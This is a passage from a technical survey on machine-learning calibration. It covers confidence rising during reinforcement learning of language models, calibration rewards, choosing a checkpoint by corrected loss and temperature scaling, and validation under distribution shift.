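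Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that both training and benchmarks reward confident guessing over admitting ignorance, because when "I don't know" scores zero, any guess with some chance of being right does better.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. On competition problems, average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

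The confidence levels are harder to interpret than the trend. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. By that definition, a 1,000-token response with a confidence of 0.98 would need a typical token probability of about 0.99998. The reported figures look more like per-token averages, which don't estimate the chance that the answer is right.

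Ma and colleagues also prove that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong, because a model that splits its probability between two correct responses gets the same reward. The reward therefore allows the model to collapse onto one response but doesn't require it.

During RL, a model's confidence can also become less reliable for ranking its answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question by their average log-probability per token. As accuracy rose, the AUC, which measures how often the correct answer scores higher, steadily fell. Sharpening confidence uniformly can't explain this, because it would leave the order of the answers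 unchanged.

Their explanation is that GRPO in effect maximizes the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose one model has gaps of +3 and −1 on two pairs of answers, and another has +0.5 and +0.4. The first has the larger average gap, 1 against 0.45, but ranks one of its pairs wrongly. GRPO can therefore improve its objective while the ranking gets worse, although the proof doesn't show that this must happen. When they replaced the average gap with a loss that gives more weight to badly ranked pairs, calibration improved and accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's.

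*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracks the whole distribution of confidence scores while Qwen3-8B is trained on competition mathematics. The distribution moved towards higher values, quickly at first and then more slowly, until about step 100. The score is high when a few tokens have nearly all the probability, so the increase shows that predictions became sharper but does not measure calibration.

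The setting was also unusual, because the model trained on test problems without being given the correct answers and was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Rewarding agreement directly makes it poor evidence of correctness. In a related run with Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose much faster under this reward than under training with correct answers. Agreement soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

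### Training a model to report its confidence

Researchers can add a reward for good calibration. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The first statement should estimate how often the model solves the problem, and the second whether this particular answer is right. For one attempt at a problem, the reward is

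$$R = c + f + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \bar c)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\bigr]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar c$ is the share of correct answers over all attempts at the problem, and $f$ is 1 if the response has the required format. A squared penalty is smallest on average when the stated probability is the true one, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

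Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on new problems and on three question sets outside mathematics: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard). The table gives the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Test | 7B, before RL | 7B, correctness reward only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, before RL | 30B, correctness reward only | 30B, CALIBER |
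|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

The larger model, when trained with a correctness reward alone, seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, because its accuracy and ECE sum to between 0.99 and 1.00 on all four tests. Its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers barely better than chance.

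Calibration training carried over to the other subjects, but not completely. On SimpleQA, both models answered only about 5% of questions correctly. If the smaller model was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.296 means its average confidence was still about 35%.

Lower ECE didn't always mean that a model's confidence had become better at separating right from wrong answers. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 after RL, but its AUC for separating the two barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. It had become less confident on science questions in general. The larger model's AUC rose from 0.626 to 0.731. In Wang, Hofweber and colleagues' work, add-ons trained on trivia also transferred poorly to biomedical questions, where those trained on later checkpoints lost most of their advantage over those trained on earlier ones.

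The choice of target affected how well calibration carried over to subjects outside mathematics. Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped, so that the first statement had to predict one attempt and the second had to predict the average. On mathematics, the smaller swapped model was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER, with an ECE of 0.024. Outside mathematics, swapping raised ECE in all six comparisons, including from 0.025 to 0.143 for the larger model on GPQA. A developer who tested the smaller model only on problems like the training data would have picked the version that transferred less well.

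It is less clear whether improving calibration must reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, because raising the probability of correct answers also tends to raise confidence. Their proof holds accuracy fixed while improving calibration, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. They avoid the conflict by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which cut Qwen3-8B's average ECE on mathematics from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy. CALIBER, which adds its rewards together, was 0.9 and 1.6 points less accurate on mathematics than training for correctness alone. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together on both mathematics and code. Its method reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens.

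## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

A developer usually keeps only one checkpoint from a training run. The common method for choosing it is early stopping. The developer scores the model on held-out validation data after every epoch, ends training when the score has not improved for a set number of epochs (the patience), and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The choice depends on which score the developer uses and how closely the validation data resemble the data the model will be used on.

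Suppose that a two-way classifier has the same confidence on every validation question at a given epoch:

| | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| NLL | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.565 |
| NLL with confidence set to the accuracy | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.405 |

Epoch 10 has the best calibration, epoch 20 has the lowest loss and epoch 30 has the highest accuracy. If the developer is going to correct the confidence afterwards, epoch 30 is the best choice, although its uncorrected loss is the highest of the three.

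Calibration alone is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint, because a model that is almost always wrong can still be well calibrated. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, saved 51 checkpoints in each of several hundred image-classification runs. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the checkpoint with the lowest ECE on validation data was step 0, before any training, in 94.4% of runs. Checkpoints chosen this way had an average accuracy of 2.55% on the test domain.

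### Splitting the loss in two

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. NLL is proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The expected value of any proper loss $\ell$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[d(f(X), C)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[e(C)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

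Here $f(X)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $C$ holds the true frequencies of the answers among all inputs that receive that same prediction. The term $d$ is the extra loss from predicting $f(X)$ instead of $C$, and $e$ is the loss that remains when the model predicts $C$. For NLL they are

$$d(f, C) = \sum_k C_k \ln\frac{C_k}{f_k}, \qquad e(C) = -\sum_k C_k \ln C_k$$

At epoch 30 in the example, the model predicts 0.98 where the true frequency is 0.86. Its loss of 0.565 consists of a calibration error of 0.160 and a refinement error of 0.405.

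The split is older than deep learning, but $C$ is hard to estimate when there are many classes. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove an equivalent form that avoids estimating it directly:

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\bigl(g(f(X)), Y\bigr)\right]$$

The minimum is over all functions $g$ that turn predicted probabilities into new ones. Refinement error is the loss left after the best such correction, and calibration error is the loss that the correction removes. A developer can estimate both by fitting a correction and measuring the loss before and after.

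Refinement error contains more information than accuracy. Suppose one two-way classifier is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. Another is always right on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest, and its confidence shows which answers are guesses. Both have 80% accuracy, but their refinement errors are 0.500 and 0.277.

### Stop on the corrected loss, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling as the correction. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and a temperature $T$, the new probabilities are

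$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017, fitting $T$ by minimizing NLL on validation data. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with about 10,000 parameters on that dataset, overfitted the validation set and raised ECE to 25.5%.

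The procedure of Berta and colleagues has four steps:

1. After each epoch, compute the model's logits on the validation set.
2. Fit the temperature that gives these logits the lowest NLL, and record that NLL.
3. When training ends, keep the epoch with the lowest recorded value.
4. Apply that epoch's temperature to the model.

Fitting the temperature takes little extra computation. The NLL has a single minimum as a function of $1/T$, so 30 rounds of halving an interval are enough to find it. Fitting and scoring the temperature on the same validation examples worked as well as cross-validation with only one number to fit, though reusing examples this way is normally risky.

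They trained an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet on three image datasets for 300 epochs, ten times each. The table gives the average test NLL after temperature scaling for each way of choosing the epoch.

| | Lowest validation NLL | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest corrected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
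| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The gain over ordinary early stopping was about 3% on CIFAR-100, well beyond the variation between runs, and close to zero on SVHN. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100 but rose by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. Choosing the checkpoint by Brier score, which requires no fitting, did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not on CIFAR-100.

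Berta and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. Choosing by corrected loss usually gave the better result on datasets with at least 10,000 examples. On smaller ones the results were too noisy to tell which criterion was better, presumably because a small validation set makes estimates unreliable. Choosing by ordinary validation loss tended to give the earliest epoch, by corrected loss a later one, and by accuracy a late one.

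Their theory explains why the two errors need not reach their minimum together. It uses two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier with weights $w$. If $w^*$ is the best possible weight vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the inputs, two numbers determine both errors:

$$a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}, \qquad \|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

The first quantity, $a_w$, measures how well the classifier's direction matches the best one, and it alone determines accuracy and refinement error. The second measures how confident the classifier is. The classifier is calibrated when the two are equal, which training does not guarantee. Temperature scaling can always make them equal by rescaling $w$, which leaves $a_w$ unchanged.

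They then calculated both errors for classifiers trained with different strengths of weight decay, in the limit of many dimensions and many examples. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error is lowest at a stronger weight decay than refinement error is. When a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, the order reverses. Choosing the weight decay by refinement error lowered the final loss by 2% in one typical case and by up to 25% in the most favourable cases. The calculation doesn't vary training time, so it applies to early stopping only through the rough equivalence between weight decay and early stopping that Wu and colleagues established.

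The corrected loss also helps with the conflicting advice about rising validation loss. If validation loss is rising but the corrected loss is still falling, the classifier is still getting better at telling the classes apart, and only its confidence has become miscalibrated. If both are rising, temperature scaling cannot undo the harm from the extra training.

### When processing the model changes the best epoch

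Temperature scaling is one of several adjustments developers make to a model after training. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) showed that such adjustments can reverse the ranking of epochs. It studied temperature scaling, weight averaging over all checkpoints up to a given epoch, and ensembling, which averages the logits of several separately trained networks. Temperature scaling can change which epoch has the lowest loss but not which has the highest accuracy, while the other two can change both.

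Reversals were most common with noisy labels. One experiment trained on CIFAR-10 images using an incorrect label from a human annotator wherever one was available, so about 40% of the labels were wrong. A single network's test error was lowest around epoch 5 and then rose. The error of the averaged weights kept falling from epoch 5 to epoch 50, and an ensemble of averaged networks performed best around epoch 60. The table compares choosing the epoch by validation score before processing with choosing it by validation score after processing. In both cases, the processing is weight averaging followed by temperature scaling.

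| Test error | No processing | Epoch chosen before processing | Epoch chosen after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong labels | 28.6% | 27.1% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 46.8% | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| FMoW satellite images, ID | 43.2% | 42.7% | 39.9% |

With clean labels, the order of the steps makes no difference. With noisy labels, most of the benefit of averaging comes from training longer than you would if you went by the single network's curve. The test labels contain the same kind of noise, so even the lowest achievable error in the two noisy rows is high.

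Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to unstable memorization. With the noisiest labels, the network's answers to mislabelled training images flipped between epochs about twice as often as its answers to correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of the fluctuation but keeps stable patterns, including those the network is still learning from correct labels. The researchers also found that the best temperature rose during training, as expected if the logits keep growing.

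They also saw a reversal in a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, when they fine-tuned it on chat data. Its accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell between epochs 2 and 3, while the averaged model's accuracy rose. They report that choosing the epoch after processing rather than before made the gain over the unprocessed model more than 1.5 times as large, which is a ratio of gains and not of the scores themselves.

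### Ranking checkpoints and ending a run

Early stopping uses one score for two decisions, when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, separated them. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a 50-layer ResNet on two image collections, always to the end of a fixed schedule. They then compared choosing from the complete run with choosing only from the checkpoints that a patience of 20 epochs would have left. Their measure is the share of the best available test score that the choice gives up:

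$$\Delta = \frac{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{chosen}}}{m_{\text{best}}}$$

The table shows the 95th percentile of this gap for networks trained with cross-entropy, so one run in twenty did worse. The macro-F1 score gives every class equal weight, however rare. C-Loss is a loss with an upper limit.

| Validation score | Tables, macro-F1, complete run | Tables, macro-F1, patience | Images, accuracy, complete run | Images, accuracy, patience |
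|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| The target score itself | 0.171 | 0.434 | 0.018 | 0.030 |

The score that the developer cares about works best for ranking the checkpoints of a complete tabular run but worst for deciding when to end the run. This is probably because accuracy and macro-F1 move in jumps. The smallest tabular datasets leave about 135 validation examples, so one answer changes accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and 20 epochs can easily pass without a new best score. A patience of 20 epochs is very short for tabular runs that lasted up to 20,000 epochs, and a longer patience might have removed most of the difference.

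Cross-entropy probably ranked the image checkpoints poorly because a few confident errors can dominate it. C-Loss has an upper limit that prevents this. No score, including C-Loss, was best in every setting. All the gaps are somewhat too large because they are measured against the best test score in hindsight, which is partly luck.

With language models, choosing a checkpoint by even a good validation measure may not beat keeping the last one. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models from four families, mostly on mathematics problems. The best and worst checkpoints within a run typically differed by 3.5 points in accuracy, which suggested that selection could help. But in 60 mathematics runs with a little over 300 validation examples, the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL was on average 0.70 points less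 accurate than the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of the model's written answers gained only 0.01 points over the last checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35.

Using the full validation set instead of 32 examples slightly raised the accuracy of the checkpoints chosen by written answers, by 0.32 points. The results were similar in a repetition on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, where choosing by NLL lost 0.96 points and choosing by written answers gave no clear gain over the last checkpoint. These runs were short, at most 756 steps, and the test questions were like the training data. The last checkpoint is a much riskier default when accuracy on shifted data peaks early, as it did on the card game.

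### When the test data will be shifted

Validation on familiar data can still identify the best checkpoint for shifted data, even if the model does much worse there, as long as the same checkpoint ranks first on both. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that if the shift changes which model is best, measuring validation loss more precisely does not help.

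No rule for choosing a checkpoint is safe against every shift, as Liu and colleagues show with a short proof. If two checkpoints disagree about some input, the target domain could consist only of that input. Either checkpoint could then be the right choice, depending on the input's label there, and we can't tell which from the familiar data. Any selection method therefore relies on an assumption about how the target differs from the training data.

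Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three such assumptions using seven image datasets, each with several domains. They held one domain out as the target and chose among 20 random settings of each training method by one of three scores:

- **Accuracy on the training domains**, using examples held back from each. This assumes that the target is similar to them.
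- **Accuracy on a left-out training domain.** They trained extra models, each without one of the domains, and tested each on the domain it had missed. This assumes that the target differs from the training domains in the way they differ from one another.
- **Accuracy on the target domain itself**, which needs labelled target data.

| Target accuracy, ordinary training | Training domains | Left-out domain | Target domain |
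|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Terra Incognita (animals at new camera sites) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Average of all seven datasets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

Validation on a left-out domain did worst, even though it seems to imitate a shift most closely. Most of the gap came from Colored MNIST, which has only two training domains, so leaving one out left only one to train on. On the other six datasets, it was less than a point behind. Labelled target data helped most on Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where selecting with it instead of with data from the training domains added 6.5 and 5.5 points, respectively.

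This comparison is more about choosing training settings than choosing a checkpoint. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on target data, they considered only the final checkpoint of each run, to limit access to the target domain. The 1.9-point advantage may therefore understate how much target labels help.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares checkpoints from the same 10,000-step runs, which isolates the effect of checkpoint choice. When three domain generalization techniques were combined, choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on the training domains captured 53% of the improvement available from the best checkpoint in one scenario and 26% in another. The best checkpoint is again best partly by chance, so some of the missing improvement could never be captured.

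Training length can substantially affect forecasting error. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists errors for three models trained for 5, 20 or 100 epochs and tested on data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For one of them, a convolutional network, 20 epochs gave the lowest error on the earlier data, but 5 epochs gave the lowest on the pandemic data. Its pandemic error was 18% higher with 20 epochs than with 5. Another model did best with 100 epochs in both periods.

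The setting with the best validation score can be a good choice even when another setting does better on a shifted test set. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the training setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one shifted test set in five of six searches. But averaged over three such sets of polyp images, the setting chosen by validation was the best. The differences in best epoch on the CIFAR-10 variants were also harmless.

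A developer can also validate on data that are shifted differently from the target. *OoD-Bench* (2021) states that this assumes models which do well on the shifted validation set also do well on the target. Boglioni and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that assumption, and direct tests have had mixed results. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on recognizing new combinations of familiar attributes. Validating on one combination held out of training usually led to a worse choice than validating on familiar combinations, but choices based on familiar combinations still scored 9.26 points lower on average than the best possible choice.

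In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), accuracy on the training data was highest at the last epoch of fine-tuning, while accuracy on related images retrieved from elsewhere was highest at the first. Selecting by a score that combined the two gave epoch 3. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested more elaborate criteria, based on differences among the training domains, but found no reliable gain on datasets not used to design them.

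Liu and colleagues propose a more modest rule for runs with several training domains. It keeps every checkpoint within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then picks the one with the best combination of NLL and calibration. Over 360 runs, this lowered target NLL by 0.030 on average, and accuracy rose by 0.21 points (interval −0.06 to 0.50). The rule takes little compute, but accuracy can still fall in individual runs. In a larger set of 540 runs, which includes those used to develop the rule, 14% lost at least a point of target accuracy.

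Even with labelled target data, the checkpoint that scores best can be a flawed one. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) examines models that brighten dark photographs. In one benchmark, the reference images in the test set are darker than those used for training. Test scores in both runs were best at step 2,000, because the model was still leaving its pictures too dark and so happened to match the darker references. Validation scores at that step were about 3 decibels below their best.

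Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on familiar data also discards any model that is more robust but somewhat less accurate on that data, a weakness that Teney and colleagues identified.

### Why a temperature can stop fitting

Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. Miller and colleagues' model of two normally distributed classes shows what happens otherwise. Let the classifier's score on one class have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, with mean $-m$ on the other. For an input with score $t$, the true log-odds are $2mt/s^2$, and the right temperature makes the logits match them. If a shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, the log-odds become $2\alpha m t/(\gamma^2 s^2)$, so

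$$T_{\text{shifted}} = \frac{\gamma^2}{\alpha}\,T_{\text{familiar}}$$

Suppose a classifier is 97.7% accurate on familiar data, and a shift doubles the spread of its scores without moving their means. Accuracy drops to 84% and the right temperature quadruples, so the classifier is badly overconfident if it keeps its old temperature. If the shift instead halves both the means and the spread, as lower contrast might, accuracy stays at 97.7% but the right temperature halves, so the old one leaves the classifier underconfident.

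Estimating $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ requires data from the target, because the validation set contains no information about either. Choosing a checkpoint by its corrected loss has the same problem, because both the temperature and the loss come from the familiar data.

### Averaging the old model with the new

Fine-tuning often trades robustness for accuracy on the new task, and every checkpoint along the way is a different compromise. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed combining the two ends of the run. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the pretrained model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, the combined model has parameters

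$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The pretrained model must already be able to do the task, as CLIP can by comparing an image with written class names.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' logits. Suppose that on a shifted image, the fine-tuned model's logit for the correct answer is 1 below its logit for a wrong answer, while the pretrained model's is 3 above its logit for the same wrong answer. The averaged model then puts the correct answer ahead by 1, so it keeps the pretrained model's answer. When fine-tuning changes all the layers of a deep network, the two kinds of averaging are no longer equivalent, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Averaging a pretrained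 model with its fine-tuned version works because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays close enough to them that the models in between also perform well.

Wortsman and colleagues' method improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, while accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. A year earlier, Andreassen and colleagues had found no way to keep effective robustness to the end of fine-tuning. Users of the method still have to choose $\alpha$, and they cannot tell from familiar data which value is best under shift, but a fixed value of 0.5 worked well in Wortsman and colleagues' tests.

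Ranjan and colleagues later tested a different average, over the checkpoints of a single run, on shifted satellite images. When they chose the epoch by the unaveraged model's score, averaging followed by temperature scaling raised the error slightly, from 49.3% to 49.7%. Choosing the epoch by the score after both steps lowered the error to 46.8%, and an ensemble of eight such runs lowered it to 41.6%. Their validation images were also shifted, so a developer with only familiar data might not choose the same epoch.

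### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have plenty of data from the target domain but no labels for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a confidence threshold to estimate a model's accuracy on such data. The developer sets the threshold on labelled familiar data, so that the share of inputs with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90%, then 90% of the inputs have confidence above the threshold. The estimate of target accuracy is the share of unlabelled target inputs with confidence above the same threshold.

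The developer has to refit the threshold for every checkpoint. In the linear classifier from the discussion of growing logits, confidence on all inputs rose from 0.91 to 0.99 between steps 100 and 10,000, but no answer changed. With a threshold fixed at 0.95, estimated accuracy would jump from 0% to 100%. Refitting corrects for any such drift, as long as the order of the confidences stays the same.

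The method doesn't remove errors that come from the shift itself. The predictor that used one core and one spurious feature had 90% accuracy on familiar data. Its confidence was 0.973 on 74% of familiar inputs and 0.692 on the rest. To match 90%, the method must count as correct all of the first group and 16 of every 26 inputs in the second. On the shifted data, 38% of inputs have the higher confidence, so the estimate is 0.38 + 0.62 × 16/26, or 76%, while the true accuracy is 30%.

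Another method relies on agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when accuracies on familiar and shifted data lie on a line, the agreements of pairs of models usually lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreements and use it to predict shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of familiar inputs and 65.5% of shifted ones, and another pair on 97.7% and 88.5%. On the probit scale these points are (1, 0.4) and (2, 1.2), so the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4. A network with 93.3% familiar accuracy, or 1.5 on that scale, should have a shifted accuracy of $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%.

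A line fitted to predict shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy is useful for estimating how accurate a model will be, but not for choosing a checkpoint. If the slope is positive, the checkpoint with the highest familiar accuracy always has the highest predicted shifted accuracy. Choosing a different one requires evidence about which checkpoints lie above the line, and the fit treats deviations from the line as noise.

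Measuring how often each candidate agrees with the majority answer on the target data can help in choosing a checkpoint. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compares several rules for choosing among trained models. On iWildCam, the selection error was 9.8 when choosing by familiar validation accuracy and 0.9 when choosing by agreement with an ensemble of the candidates. On a shift from photographs to sketches, the errors were almost equal, at 0.5 and 0.4, while choosing the model with the most confident predictions on the target data had an error of 3.1. Among checkpoints from one run, choosing by confidence would tend to favour late ones simply because their logits are larger.

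Chang and colleagues applied the majority idea to the checkpoints of a single run, though on familiar kinds of questions. On the mathematics problems, choosing the checkpoint that most often gave the run's most common answer required no labels and was 0.85 points better than choosing by NLL. Its 0.15-point gain over the last checkpoint was too small to distinguish from zero. The rule is risky under a harmful shift, because if most checkpoints rely on the same spurious feature, the majority answer will be wrong and the rule will reject an early checkpoint that had it right.
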